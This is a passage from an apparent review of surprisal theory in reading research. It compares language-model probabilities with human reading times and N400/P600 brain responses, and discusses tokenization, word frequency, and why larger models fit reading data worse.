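| John entered the restaurant | – | – | 416.8 ms |
| John left the restaurant | no difference | larger | 434.8 ms |
| John entered the apartment | larger | unclear | 450.6 ms |

*Menu* is unexpected in the second and third contexts, and readers slowed down in both, with no statistically reliable difference between the two. But the N400 grew only in the third. Brouwer and colleagues explain that the word *restaurant* makes the meaning of *menu* easy to retrieve, even when John has just left. The difficulty comes afterwards, when the reader tries to make sense of a man who opens a menu outside a restaurant. A theory that gives each word one value for difficulty can't explain why one brain response changes and the other doesn't.

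Their model is a small neural network that performs the two operations in separate layers. It represents a word's form as one of 16 units, and its meaning as a list of 42 ones and zeros. It represents an interpretation by the situations in which it would be true. The researchers generated 3,000 imaginary situations, each a combination of basic facts such as "Kevin entered the cinema" and "there is a popcorn machine". The probability of an interpretation is the share of these situations in which it is true.

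The model's N400 is the change that a word causes in the retrieval layer:

N400 = 1 − cos(retrieval layer before the word, retrieval layer after it)

The cosine is 1 when two patterns of activity have the same direction, so a word that doesn't change the pattern has an N400 of 0. The same formula gives the P600 when applied to the integration layer. The model also has a version of surprisal based on the probability of the new interpretation given the old one, rather than on the probability of the word.

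In the model, sentences like the one about leaving the restaurant barely changed the N400, while those like the one about the apartment increased it. Both kinds increased the P600 and surprisal. Brouwer and colleagues conclude that surprisal, in this sense, corresponds to reading times and the P600. They think language model surprisal often predicts the N400 because expected words are usually also easy to retrieve.

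The "unclear" entry in the table is a problem for this account, which predicts a larger P600 in the apartment texts. The recordings mostly showed a continuing negative voltage instead. Brouwer and colleagues argue that a long-lasting N400 had cancelled out the P600, since the two add up to a single voltage at the scalp. When they used a regression to separate the effects of plausibility and association with the context, the predicted P600 appeared. The correction is reasonable, but the prediction would have failed without it.

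The model is also tiny, and the researchers trained it on 160 sentences about someone called Kevin entering or leaving a place and then going to something. They made the sensible sequences more frequent, so they supplied its information about what is plausible. They didn't deliberately make one kind of implausible sentence less probable than the other, but the model had slightly more difficulty with the apartment kind, in line with the average reading times.

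### How many guesses a reader needs

Neither of these models explains why reading time should depend on the logarithm of a word's probability, and many familiar algorithms don't either. The number of steps a parser like Hale's takes depends on its grammar, and GPT-2 does the same amount of computation however probable a word is. Hoover and colleagues (2023) therefore looked at algorithms that work by guessing, which take longer when a word is improbable.

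In the simplest one, the reader guesses how the sentence continues, choosing probable continuations more often than improbable ones. If the guess fits the next word, the reader stops. Otherwise the reader guesses again. Let p be the probability that a guess fits, and N the average number of guesses. The reader always makes one guess and, with probability 1 − p, has to start over:

N = 1 + (1 − p) × N, so N = 1/p

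In the earlier example, *was* had a probability of 0.02 after "The hiker found the dog" and 0.2 after "The hiker found that the dog", so the reader needs 50 guesses on average in the first sentence and 5 in the second. The average number of guesses, N, is 1/p, which equals 2 to the power of the surprisal, so each extra bit doubles it. A word with 10 bits of surprisal takes about a thousand guesses, and a word with 20 bits takes about a million.

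People can't be reading in quite this way. Even if each guess took only a hundredth of a millisecond, a word with 20 bits of surprisal would take more than ten seconds to read, whereas Smith and Levy estimate that this much surprisal adds about 75 milliseconds.

Hoover and colleagues also consider a more efficient reader, who never repeats a failed guess. A wrong analysis with probability *u* comes up before the right one, with probability *p*, in *u* / (*u* + *p*) of cases. Adding up these chances for all the wrong analyses, plus one for the final guess, gives the average number of guesses. Suppose again that the right analysis has a probability of 0.02. If the remaining 0.98 is divided equally among 49 wrong analyses, each has an even chance of coming up before the right one, and the reader needs 25.5 guesses on average. If it is divided equally between two, each almost always comes up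 before the right one, but the reader has only those two to rule out and needs 2.9 guesses on average.

The surprisal is 5.64 bits in both cases. If people read this way, the work depends on the number of rival analyses as well as the word's probability, so Levy's causal bottleneck doesn't exist. When Hoover and colleagues simulated 1,000 analyses, a few very probable and most rare, the number of guesses still rose more than in proportion to surprisal.

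Guessing should make reading times for surprising words more variable as well as longer. In the simple version, the standard deviation of the number of guesses is nearly as large as the average. It is about 49.5 when the average is 50, and 4.5 when the average is 5. Standard surprisal theory makes no prediction about this variability.

Hoover and colleagues tested both predictions using self-paced reading times from the Natural Stories corpus and surprisals from eleven language models, ranging from a 5-gram model to the largest GPT-3. Reading times became more variable as surprisal increased. They also rose more steeply at higher surprisals when the surprisals came from the better language models. Among the eight GPT-type models, how well a model predicted the text accounted for 61% of the variation in how steeply the curve of reading time against surprisal bent upwards.

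The evidence for variability is more useful than the evidence for a curve. Shain and colleagues, with far more data, trusted the straight line they got with GPT-2 because that model fit the reading times better. Hoover and colleagues trust the larger models because they predict text better. They suggest that weaker models assign too much surprisal to words that people find easy, which makes a curve look straight. Their paper appeared two years before anyone announced that the corpus's self-paced reading times were misaligned by one word, so both findings need checking against the corrected data. Even a clear upward bend would be much gentler than the exponential increase that simple guessing predicts.

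A model can use guessing without spending more time on surprising words. An earlier model by Levy and others keeps a fixed number of analyses and makes the same number of guesses at every word. Difficulty in this model is the chance that none of the analyses fits. With 50 independent guesses, the chance of failing at *was* is 0.98^50, or 36%, in the sentence without *that* and about 1 in 70,000 in the sentence with it. Hoover and colleagues note that a version that kept guessing until it succeeded would again need exponentially more guesses for more surprising words.

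### Misspelled words

Surprisal theory assumes that an improbable word changes the reader's beliefs a great deal. Hoover (2024), in *The Cost of Information*, argues that this assumption fails for misspellings. Any particular misspelling is very improbable, but it hardly changes the beliefs of a reader who can tell which word the writer meant. Hoover proposes that processing difficulty depends on how much a word changes the reader's beliefs about meaning.

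In a summary of this work, Vigly gives the example of someone who writes "I love the quaint English" followed by *langauge*. Suppose the reader expected *countryside* with a probability of 3/4 and *language* with 1/4, and that someone who means *language* types *langauge* one time in eight. Then:

p(*langauge*) = 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, so its surprisal is 5 bits

The reader's belief that the writer means *language* rises from 1/4 to 1, a revision of 2 bits. The other 3 bits of surprisal come from the spelling and don't affect the meaning. In Levy's derivation, the surprisal and the revision were equal because the structures included the exact words. A reader guessing meanings would need 4 guesses on average to reach *language*, whereas a reader guessing the exact misspelling would need 32.

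Hoover tested the idea on 104 people, each of whom read 51 short texts. One text described a woman who tripped over a rug in front of everyone and felt deeply *embarrassed*. Other versions replaced *embarrassed* with *innovative* or with a misspelling of either word (*embarrsased* or *innovaitve*). All 21 language models assigned misspellings of the expected words an average surprisal of more than 14 nats (about 20 bits). At Smith and Levy's rate, that should slow readers by roughly 70 milliseconds compared with the correct spelling. But people read misspellings of expected words at about their normal speed, while unexpected words slowed them down whether or not they were misspelled.

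This is strong evidence against using a language model's surprisal for the printed letters as a measure of difficulty, but weaker evidence against surprisal theory. Some readers may not have noticed the mistakes and so perceived a highly predictable word. Hoover acknowledges this possibility, and that the experiment didn't include a direct calculation of the change in belief. Vigly, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehension effort as the cost of inference*, later used a noisy-channel model, in which readers work out the intended words from input that may contain errors. They found that reading effort followed the change in belief rather than surprisal. A surprisal theorist can accept all of this by calculating surprisal for the intended word, but then needs a theory of how readers get from the letters to that word.

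### Probability as a cue to structure

Slaats and Martin object that surprisal is a metric rather than an explanation. They think people use probability as a cue to the structure of a sentence, so probability helps people build the structure but can't replace it. People understand combinations of words they have never encountered before, which would be hard to explain if they knew only how often words occur together.

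Slaats, Meyer and Martin, in *Lexical Surprisal Shapes the Time Course of Syntactic Structure Building* (2024), looked for this effect in brain activity. They recorded the magnetic fields produced by the brains of 24 Dutch speakers listening to 49 minutes of fairy tales (8,551 words). They drew a syntactic tree for every sentence and counted how many parts of the tree each word completed. In "the train arrived", for example, *train* completes the phrase *the train*. Both this count and surprisal helped predict slow changes in the brain signal.

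Slaats and colleagues estimated the brain's response to completed structure separately for words with high and low surprisal. The response came about 150 milliseconds later for high-surprisal words when an n-gram model supplied the probabilities, and about 190 milliseconds later when GPT-2 did. They take this as evidence that listeners use probability to infer structure, and so build it sooner when a word is predictable.

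Surprising words also tend to be long. Words with high surprisal under the n-gram model lasted 320 milliseconds on average, compared with 170 for the others. Slaats and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on about half the words, chosen so that both groups had the same range of durations. The delays of 150 and 190 milliseconds come from this analysis. Dividing the words by surprisal predicted the brain signal better than dividing them at random only after this correction. With the n-gram probabilities, the response to word frequency showed no delay, so slower recognition of surprising words probably doesn't explain the delays.

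The result shows that probability and structure interact, and a theory of comprehension should explain that interaction. It is less clear that one is a cue to the other. The words came from ordinary stories rather than a controlled experiment, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The size of the delay also seemed to vary across the sensors.

### Coverage and interpretability

A supporter of large language models can reply that theories that specify the mechanism explain much less. GPT-2 provides a surprisal for every word of any English text, and Wilcox and colleagues tested surprisal in eleven languages. The model by Brouwer and colleagues has a vocabulary of 16 words. Nour Eddine and colleagues model the N400, Hoover and colleagues model reading time, and nobody has combined these accounts into a theory that predicts both.

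Narrow coverage is a weakness when researchers also write the model's training data, because they can build in the result they want to explain, even unintentionally. But wide coverage has a weakness too. In ordinary text, words that fit the context well are usually both easy to retrieve and plausible, so a good average fit can't separate retrieval from integration the way the restaurant texts could. When the small model gets something wrong, a researcher can also find out whether the fault lies in retrieval, in integration or in the situations it learned from. Nair and Phillips likewise value the predictive coding models because the models' measures correspond to stated cognitive processes. The model by Ohams and colleagues suggests that a model can have wider coverage and still keep this correspondence.

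Another reply is that several of these theories themselves depend on language models. Hoover and colleagues and Slaats and colleagues both took probabilities from GPT-type models. How much this matters depends on the claim. All 21 language models rated the misspellings as highly surprising, and Slaats and colleagues found a similar delay with GPT-2 and with an n-gram model that used only the two preceding words, so these findings don't depend on the peculiarities of one opaque model. But the curve that Hoover and colleagues found bends more or less depending on which model supplies the surprisals.

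The sampling theory also needs a list of the possible analyses and the probability of each, because a reader who never repeats a failed guess takes longer when there are many rival analyses. GPT-2 gives only the total probability of *was*. A grammar like Hale's can list the analyses and divide the probability among them, but it covers far fewer sentences. In *A Model of Approximate and Incremental Noisy-Channel Language Processing*, Clark, Vigly and colleagues are trying to close this gap for sentences with errors, where researchers have lacked working models that can handle whatever people say or write.

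## Which kinds of information a model's probability combines

Very different combinations of information can give a word the same surprisal. A researcher needs to know which kinds of information contributed to it unless Levy's causal bottleneck exists, meaning that they affect processing difficulty only through surprisal.

### Equal surprisal from different sources

In the invented example that illustrated Levy's derivation, *was* had a surprisal of 5.64 bits. Now compare "The hiker found that the dog limped." The word *that* has already signalled a new clause, so the structure is certain, but *limped* is an uncommon verb. Suppose its probability is 0.02:

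*was*: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so 3.32 bits (structure) + 2.32 bits (word) = 5.64 bits

*limped*: 1 × 0.02 = 0.02, so 0 bits (structure) + 5.64 bits (word) = 5.64 bits

A regression with a single weight for surprisal predicts the same delay at both words. But suppose readers need 20 milliseconds for each bit of structural surprisal and only 4 for each bit of any other kind. The true delays would then be 76 milliseconds at *was* and 23 at *limped*.

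The difference might never show up in reading times on ordinary text. If structure supplied 5% of the surprisal of every word in a novel, each bit would add 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.8 milliseconds, and reading time would rise linearly with surprisal. A weight of 4.8 milliseconds per bit would fit the novel, but it would predict the same 27-millisecond increase for *was* and *limped*.

Slaats and Martin's Dutch sentences show that surprisal can rise by similar amounts for different reasons. An n-gram model gives *man* 7.1 bits in the Dutch equivalent of "A man was lying in the street". Replacing *man* with *goldfish* adds 8.3 bits because people seldom mention goldfish, while replacing it with the plural *men* adds 7.8 bits because the sentence becomes ungrammatical.

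### What networks learn from shuffled sentences

Slaats and Martin conclude that surprisal mostly reflects the frequency of individual words. They compared networks trained on normal sentences with networks trained on shuffled ones. The two networks' surprisals had a correlation of 0.92 with the small invented grammar, and about the same with film subtitles. In each case they shared more than 80% of their variance, even though one network was trained without normal word order.

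This is slightly too strong for the subtitles, because shuffling the words within a sentence preserves which words occur together. A network could still learn from shuffled subtitles that *sugar* is more likely when *coffee* is nearby. The high correlation is good evidence that word order contributed little to the differences between words in these networks, but frequency need not account for all the rest.

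Two further simulations with the invented grammar complicate the conclusion. When Slaats and Martin doubled the frequency of three words relative to others of the same category, the new network's surprisals still had a correlation of 0.84 with the original ones. When they instead put objects before verbs, which leaves every word's frequency unchanged, the correlation fell to 0.44. This was far lower than the correlation for the network trained on shuffled text, which had learned no word order. Frequency dominates the comparison with shuffled text partly because a network trained on such text makes no strong predictions about word order that could be wrong.

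They also tested whether a classifier could identify a language from its surprisals alone. They trained networks on the Spanish translation of the subtitles, normal and shuffled, and trained the classifier to sort surprisals into English and Spanish. With normal text, it was right 63.8% of the time from a single value and 74.1% from ten in a row. With shuffled text, accuracy rose to 66.2% and 84.2%. Much of this accuracy came from exact values that occurred in only one of the languages, so they rounded the surprisals to one decimal place. Accuracy from ten values was then 68.0% for normal text and 82.3% for shuffled text.

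So the classifier wasn't recognising English or Spanish grammar. It may have done better on shuffled text because a word's surprisal varies less when the network can't use word order, which would make each common word's value easier to recognise. The result shows that grammar is hard to infer from surprisals, but not that it has no influence on them, since training on normal sentences lowered surprisals in both experiments.

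These figures also don't measure how much syntax contributes to GPT-2's surprisals. They come from long short-term memory networks, an older type of model, and Slaats and Martin expect other designs to give different numbers. But any model that predicts text well has to use both word frequency and word order, so its surprisals will combine them.

### Frequency and context

Frequency is the one ingredient that researchers can separate exactly. A word's surprisal equals the surprisal it would have without any context, minus the amount by which the context makes it more likely. The second quantity is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

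PMI = log₂ [p(word | context) / p(word)]

Suppose *sugar* makes up one in every 16,384 words of English text, so its surprisal without context is 14 bits. After *cream and*, its probability is 1/2, so its surprisal is 1 bit. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between *sugar* and this context is the difference, 13 bits.

Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction*, point out that PMI and surprisal predict reading times equally well once frequency is in the regression. The algebra is short. Let F be the surprisal without context, and let *b* and *d* be the weights on F and on surprisal:

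b × F + d × surprisal = b × F + d × (F − PMI) = (b + d) × F − d × PMI

Both regressions make identical predictions, but the weight on frequency is *b* in one and *b + d* in the other. The apparent size of frequency's effect therefore depends on which of the two equivalent measures the regression also includes.

Neither measure reflects context alone, because both correlate with frequency. Opedal and colleagues therefore removed the part of surprisal that frequency could predict and used the remainder. Context then accounted for a much smaller share of the variation in reading times, and they suggest that earlier studies may have overstated its role. But their method attributes to frequency all the variation that the two share. A surprisal theorist could reply that frequency matters because it is the best guide to the next word when the context gives little information, so the shared variation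 also reflects prediction.

It is more useful to ask whether word frequency still matters after controlling for surprisal. In *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading*, Shain (2024) gives the example that *beer* is easier than *cauldron* after "She purchased a", but harder after "She stirred the boiling". If common words are easy only because they are usually more predictable, adding frequency to a regression that already includes surprisal should not improve its predictions. If readers also have to retrieve each word from memory, and retrieve common words faster, adding frequency should improve the predictions whatever the context.

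Shain used GPT-2 surprisal and the same six sets of English reading data as the large study of the shape of the curve. Shain counted word frequencies in 6.5 billion words of web text chosen to resemble GPT-2's training data, so that frequency and surprisal would reflect similar text. Adding frequency to a regression that already included surprisal improved predictions for unseen data in 10 of 11 comparisons, and adding surprisal to one that already included frequency improved them in 9 of 11. The effect of frequency depended on how predictable the word was in only one comparison, and this interaction was weak.

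Some controlled experiments have found an interaction between word frequency and predictability. *Parafoveal preview differentially modulates word frequency and contextual predictability effects during reading* found none, and notes that the studies that have found one include some with extremely predictable words. Wong and colleagues consider the relationship between frequency and predictability far from clear. Still, there is strong evidence that each has its own effect in ordinary reading.

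The causal bottleneck could still hold if the language model's probabilities are inaccurate and frequency improves the regression only by correcting them. In *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal*, Adam Goodkind and Klinton Bicknell tested this explanation. They took a neural model with a perplexity of about 73 on British newspaper text and mixed in simpler statistics to find the share that best predicted the text. They then calculated the share that the reading times implied. For frequency, the regression weights were 12.40 on frequency and 3.05 on surprisal, so frequency's share was 12.40 / (12.40 + 3.05), or 0.80.

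| Statistic added to the model | Best share for predicting text | Share implied by reading times | Perplexity at the reading-time share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the word | 0.02 | 0.80 | 484 |
| Probability given one preceding word | 0.07 | 0.39 | 90 |
| Probability given two preceding words | 0.08 | 0.44 | 89 |

The mixture that matches readers predicts text very poorly, whereas the two shares should be similar if frequency were only correcting the model. The evidence is less secure for single preceding words, whose effect on the current word was not significant in the more flexible of two analyses (p = 0.09). The effect of two preceding words was significant in both.

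Goodkind and Bicknell offer two kinds of explanation. Readers may remember the context imperfectly, so that nearby words count for more than they should, as in lossy-context surprisal. Alternatively, a process other than prediction may favour familiar sequences. For example, the visual system may recognise common word pairs quickly. Shain leans towards imperfect memory, because a theory based only on retrieving single words doesn't explain why word pairs and triples matter.

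A Spanish experiment also suggests that much of surprisal's effect comes from nearby words. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) analysed 46,442 reading times from 45 people, using surprisals from a multilingual model that could see a limited number of preceding words. With frequency and word length controlled, the standardised effect of surprisal was 0.073 with 20 words of context, 0.062 with ten, 0.057 with five and 0.050 with three. About two thirds of the 20-word effect therefore remained when the model saw only three words. An effect of GPT-2 surprisal on reading times for a novel doesn't by itself show that readers were using the plot.

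### Association and expectation

Context can also make a word likely in more than one way. Psycholinguists distinguish association between words from expectancy, which depends on what is likely to happen next in the story. If a story says that John has left a restaurant, the word *restaurant* still brings *menu* to mind by association, but readers have little reason to expect anyone to open a menu at that point. Association and expectancy usually favor the same words, so researchers have to write unusual stories like John's to separate them.

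Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) compared language model surprisal with brain responses to words that were associated with their context but implausible in it. Surprisal predicted a larger N400 for these words even where people had shown no increase. It correctly predicted a larger P600 when a word was of the wrong kind for its verb, as in drinking a chair. But it did not predict the P600 for subtler violations of what usually happens in a familiar situation, or the graded increases in its size.

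In *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025) attribute these failures to association, which they find contaminates surprisal, especially in smaller language models. Once John has left, *menu* should be very surprising, but the word *restaurant* would still raise its probability and give it an intermediate surprisal. That value would be too high for the N400, which association can keep as small as for an expected word, and too low for the P600, which responds to expectancy and not to association. No choice of milliseconds or microvolts per bit can correct both errors, because surprisal is a single number used to represent two quantities that differ in these texts.

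This finding undermines GPT-2 as an estimate of people's expectations more than it undermines surprisal theory itself. A theorist could argue that the reader's true surprisal corresponds to the P600 and that GPT-2 estimates it badly, which is close to the view of Brouwer and colleagues. The finding also makes smaller models a questionable choice. Researchers often prefer GPT-2 small because it fits reading times well, but some of that fit could come from associations that a better model would override.

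### Who did what to whom

Reversing argument roles is a sharper test because the same words can appear in both versions of a sentence. An argument role is the part that someone or something plays in an event, such as the person serving or the person served. In *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) computed the surprisal of the verb in sentences from two earlier brain-response experiments. They used three sizes of GPT-2, two RoBERTa models and two BERT models, which, like RoBERTa, fill in blanks.

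| Change to the sentence | Plausible version | Implausible version | Early brain response in people (N400) | Increase in model surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the nouns (120 pairs) | which customer the waitress *served* | which waitress the customer *served* | little or no difference | small, and absent in GPT-2 small |
| Change the verb's form (96 pairs) | the hearty meal was *devoured* | the hearty meal was *devouring* | little or no difference | largest |
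| Replace a noun (120 pairs) | which illustrator the author had *hired* | which readers the author had *hired* | clear difference | intermediate |

People respond similarly to the first two changes. In both, the words fit together well and only the roles are wrong, and the N400 hardly changes. The language models respond to the two changes in opposite ways. GPT-2 small closely matches people on the sentences about waitresses and customers, but its response to *devouring* shows that this match doesn't come from processing roles as people do. A test limited to the waitress and customer sentences could have suggested that it did.

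Lee and colleagues suspect the models rely on particular words. Changing a noun or a verb form introduces a new word, but swapping two nouns doesn't. *Devoured* and *devouring* may also be separate items in a model's vocabulary, while people treat them as forms of one verb.

Lee and colleagues also looked for the roles inside the models. In a transformer, components called attention heads determine how much each earlier word contributes to processing the current one. In GPT-2 small, the head they examined gave the verb's subject a weight of 0.53 and its object 0.18. In the larger RoBERTa, the weights were about 0.68 and 0.06. Swapping the nouns made almost no difference to these weights, so they argue that the models identify the roles correctly but make poor use of them when predicting the verb. This evidence is limited because they chose the head that gave the subject the most weight, and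 because a head that tracks subjects may not affect the output.

This comparison uses only the N400. People do notice that customers don't serve waitresses, and such role reversals usually produce a larger P600. High surprisal at *devouring* may therefore be a reasonable prediction of total difficulty. But we can't infer when readers use roles from whether a language model is sensitive to them.

### Word pieces and words

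The probabilities also depend on how a language model divides text. GPT-2 assigns probabilities to tokens, which were defined using a compression method called byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, so a common word becomes one token while a rare word remains split into several. Token boundaries therefore reflect frequency in a collection of text rather than the parts of words that a linguist would recognise.

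Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, give the example of *don't*, which GPT-2 divides into *don* and *'t*. A standard scheme for annotating English divides it into *do* and *n't*, and splitting text at spaces leaves it whole. Punctuation causes a similar problem. A comma can be part of a number, as in "1,000", or separate two parts of a sentence, as in "in the end, he said". Several reading studies have left out every word next to a punctuation mark, although readers slow down around commas.

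Researchers usually calculate a word's surprisal by adding up the surprisals of its tokens, but this sum doesn't account for the word ending after the last token. For example, if the token *dog* has a probability of 1/8, that includes cases in which the word continues, as in *doghouse* or *dogma*. If the word continues in one-eighth of these cases, the complete word *dog* has a probability of 1/8 × 7/8, and its surprisal is 3.19 bits instead of 3. If it continued in half of them, the difference would be 1 bit.

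Kiegeland and colleagues propose that researchers choose their units first and then convert the language model to them by adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell each unit. They tried this on English eye-tracking data from 46 people who read 12 short encyclopedia excerpts. They assigned each fixation to a character, then regrouped the characters into GPT-2 tokens, single characters, words split at spaces, and words as defined by the annotation scheme. Surprisal improved predictions of first-pass time and total time on the unit for both kinds of words. It did not improve any predictions for single characters, which is unsurprising because people rarely look at one character at a time.

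In one result, with words split at spaces, surprisal helped predict the duration of the first fixation if each space was treated as part of the word before it, but not if it was treated as part of the word after it.

Researchers can't use model fit to decide which units are right, because changing the units also changes the number of reading times and the meaning of controls such as length and frequency, so the gains in log-likelihood aren't comparable. The frequency control can even describe a different unit from the surprisal. A popular tool for looking up word frequencies ignores punctuation, so it gives *and* the same frequency with or without a comma attached. Researchers can fix these measurement problems without understanding how GPT-2 works, but the problems add another component to the model's probability, one with no counterpart in any theory of reading.

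### Splitting surprisal into parts

Several researchers have tried to recover separate quantities from a language model's probabilities. In *Decomposition of surprisal*, Li and Futrell (2024) divide total surprisal between an early, shallow stage of processing and a later, deeper one. Their example is "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote." A reader may at first take *antidote* for *anecdote*, which fits the context, and only then notice the printed word.

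Their formula gives the probability that a reader takes the printed word *x* to be the word *w*:

p_shallow(w) ∝ p(w | context) × e^(−λ × distance(w, x))

The symbol ∝ means that the values are rescaled to add up to 1. The distance counts how many letters differ between the two words and adds a measure of how much their meanings differ. The number λ sets the depth of processing. At zero, the reader guesses from context and ignores the print. As λ grows, the reader settles on the word that is really there. Shallow processing lies in between. The surprisal then divides as follows:

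shallow surprisal = Σ p_shallow(w) × log₂ [p_shallow(w) / p(w | context)]

deep surprisal = total surprisal − shallow surprisal

The first line applies Levy's measure of how much a reader's beliefs change to a reader who is only partway through processing. Li and Futrell propose that the N400 is proportional to the shallow part and the P600 to the deep part.

Suppose that *anecdote* has a probability of 0.6 in this context and that *antidote* and *hearse* each have a probability of 0.01, which is a surprisal of 6.64 bits. Suppose also that, at the shallow stage, the distance from *antidote* to *anecdote* reduces the weight of *anecdote* to a tenth of its probability, and that other words are too different to matter. When the reader sees *antidote*, the weights are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for *anecdote* and 0.01 for *antidote*, which rescale to 6/7 and 1/7. When the reader sees *hearse*, no likely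 word is close enough, so the reader has to accept *hearse* at once.

| Printed word | Total surprisal | Shallow surprisal | Deep surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| antidote | 6.64 bits | 0.99 bits | 5.65 bits |
| hearse | 6.64 bits | 6.64 bits | 0 bits |

In the experiment that supplied these sentences, words like *hearse* produced a larger N400, while words like *antidote* produced a smaller increase in the N400 along with a larger P600. The decomposition predicts this difference, but total surprisal can't.

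Dividing surprisal into a shallow part and a deep part also helps explain how people respond to "The hearty meal was devouring". In Li and Futrell's simulations, this sentence increases the P600, while "The dusty tabletop was devouring" mainly increases the N400, as in people. The hearty meal sentence is close to a sensible one, so most of its surprisal falls in the deep part, which corresponds to the P600. Undivided surprisal differed most from the human N400 on sentences of this kind.

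The division depends on choices that the probabilities don't determine. Li and Futrell set the relative importance of meaning and spelling to 8 in every simulation. They also prompted a large language model to suggest words that a reader might have had in mind. When they simulated "The victims reported robbery markets", which is wrong in both grammar and meaning, the predicted P600 was too small. They suspect the suggestions caused this, because these included "robbery masterminds" but not the intended "robbery to markets". The probabilities given the context also still come from GPT-2, so if association has made a word too likely, the error affects both parts.

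A second approach replaces surprisal with a family of measures. Giulianelli, Opedal and Cotterell (2024), in *Generalized Measures of Anticipation and Responsivity in Online Language Processing*, begin by having a language model generate many continuations of the context. They give each continuation a score *g* for how it compares with the word that came, average the scores, and transform the average with a function *f*:

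generalised surprisal = f(average of g)

If *g* is 1 when a continuation begins with the word that actually comes next and 0 otherwise, its average over the model's continuations is that word's probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is surprisal. If *g* is instead the distance in meaning between the predicted word and the actual one, its average is called information value. Suppose a model always continues "He spread the warm bread with" with *butter*. *Margarine* and *socks* then both have a probability of 0, but *margarine* has a much lower information value because it is closer in meaning to *butter*.

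They tested these measures on 1,726 words from English novels for which other researchers had collected cloze responses, ratings, brain responses and reading times. Information value best predicted the N400, while surprisal did better on the P600 and reading times. Plain probability best predicted cloze probability, and surprisal best predicted people's ratings of predictability. The gains for brain responses and reading times were at least ten times smaller than those for cloze responses and ratings, so the measures' ranking on them rests on small differences. That ranking still agrees with the evidence that the N400 depends more on related meanings, while reading times and the P600 depend more on how unexpected the word is.

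Both methods partly restore the interpretability that a researcher loses by using an opaque model. Their distances are explicitly defined, so a researcher who finds that information value predicts the N400 can say that similarity to the expected words matters. But neither method explains why the language model expected those words. Applied to *was* after "The hiker found the dog", they would compare it with other words in spelling or meaning, and neither would identify the 3.32 bits due to the change of structure.

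For a sentence like that one, comparing GPT-2's surprisals with and without *that* would be simpler, and it would isolate the structural part as long as adding *that* changes nothing else about how likely *was* is. But this method requires someone to write a second version of each sentence. The newspapers and novels that people read in the studies where surprisal predicts millions of reading times so well have no such controls, and for nearly all of their words nobody can yet say what the surprisal consists of.

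## Why better language models can fit reading times worse

Smith and Levy reasoned that a language model could stand in for a reader because two accurate predictors of the same text should assign similar probabilities to its words. If so, the better a language model predicts text, the better its surprisals should predict reading times. For several years researchers found this. Since about 2022 they have mostly found the opposite, and GPT-2 small, a weak predictor of text by current standards, often fits reading times better than models many times its size.

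A word's difficulty may still grow with the reader's own surprisal, even though better language models can fit reading times worse. But the worse fit casts doubt on the claim that readers' probabilities are close to the true statistics of text. Without that claim, researchers can't assume that the model that best predicts text also best estimates what readers expect.

### The rise and fall of the fit

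In 2018 the worry was that language models were much worse than people at guessing the next word. Goodkind and Bicknell therefore checked whether the results changed as the models improved (*Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function*, 2018). They compared four n-gram models, a neural network, and two mixtures of the network with the longest n-gram model, all trained on about 0.8 billion words of news. They used each model's surprisals to predict 289,726 first-pass times from the ten newspaper readers whose data Smith and Levy had analysed.

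The weakest model, which used only the preceding word, had a perplexity of 291 and raised the regression's log-likelihood by 151. The best mixture had a perplexity of 73 and raised it by 284. A straight line relating perplexity to this gain accounted for 94% of the variation among the seven models. The neural network on its own was a little off the line. It predicted the text much better than the 5-gram model (perplexity 113 versus 169) but fit the reading times hardly any better (gain 231 versus 228).

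Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested much larger models. They used four sizes of GPT-2, five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models, the largest with 66 billion parameters. The reading data were self-paced reading times for the Natural Stories corpus and go-past times for newspaper articles. In all three families and both datasets, the smallest model gave the best fit, and the fit got worse as the models got larger. This trend was statistically significant in five of the six cases and close to significant for GPT-2 on the stories (p = 0.07). The story data came from the release later found to be misaligned by one word, but the newspaper data showed the same trend.

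Perplexity alone doesn't explain the fit, because OPT models generally predicted text better than GPT-2 models of similar size and also fit the reading times better. The content and amount of the training data seem to matter too. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023) followed models through their training and found that, for most models of current sizes, the fit improved until they had seen about two billion tokens and then declined. The Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens, so they fit best after less than 1% of their training. This reconciles the two trends, because Goodkind and Bicknell's models, with less than a billion words of training text, had not reached the point where the fit starts to decline.

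### What larger models predict too well

Oh and Schuler looked for the words responsible for the worse fit. With larger models, the regressions increasingly underestimated reading times on nouns and adjectives, especially names. They also overestimated reading times on function words such as conjunctions and *might*.

An invented example shows how one error can cause the other. Suppose people need 4 milliseconds per bit, and that *Tupelo* has 12 bits of surprisal for them and *might* has 2, so the delays are 48 and 8 milliseconds. A small model that assigns the same surprisals fits perfectly. A larger model has learned more about Tupelo and assigns it only 6 bits, but still assigns 2 to *might*. Because the regression uses one weight for both words, the least-squares fit (with no constant term) raises that weight from 4 to 7.6 milliseconds per bit. It then predicts 45.6 milliseconds for *Tupelo*,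 which is too short, and 15.2 for *might*, nearly twice the true delay.

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, confirmed that larger models fit reading times worse mainly because of rare words. They divided the words of four reading corpora into five equal groups by frequency and compared four families of models. In every corpus, the tendency for larger models to fit worse was strongest in the rarest fifth, where their surprisals were also furthest below those of smaller models.

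Copies of the Pythia models saved throughout training show how this develops. The models first learn to predict common words, and for about the first two billion tokens, large and small models assign similar surprisals. At this stage, learning about rarer words improves the fit to reading times. Later, all the models keep getting better at predicting rare words, and the large ones improve much more, but the reading times of those words become harder to predict from their surprisals.

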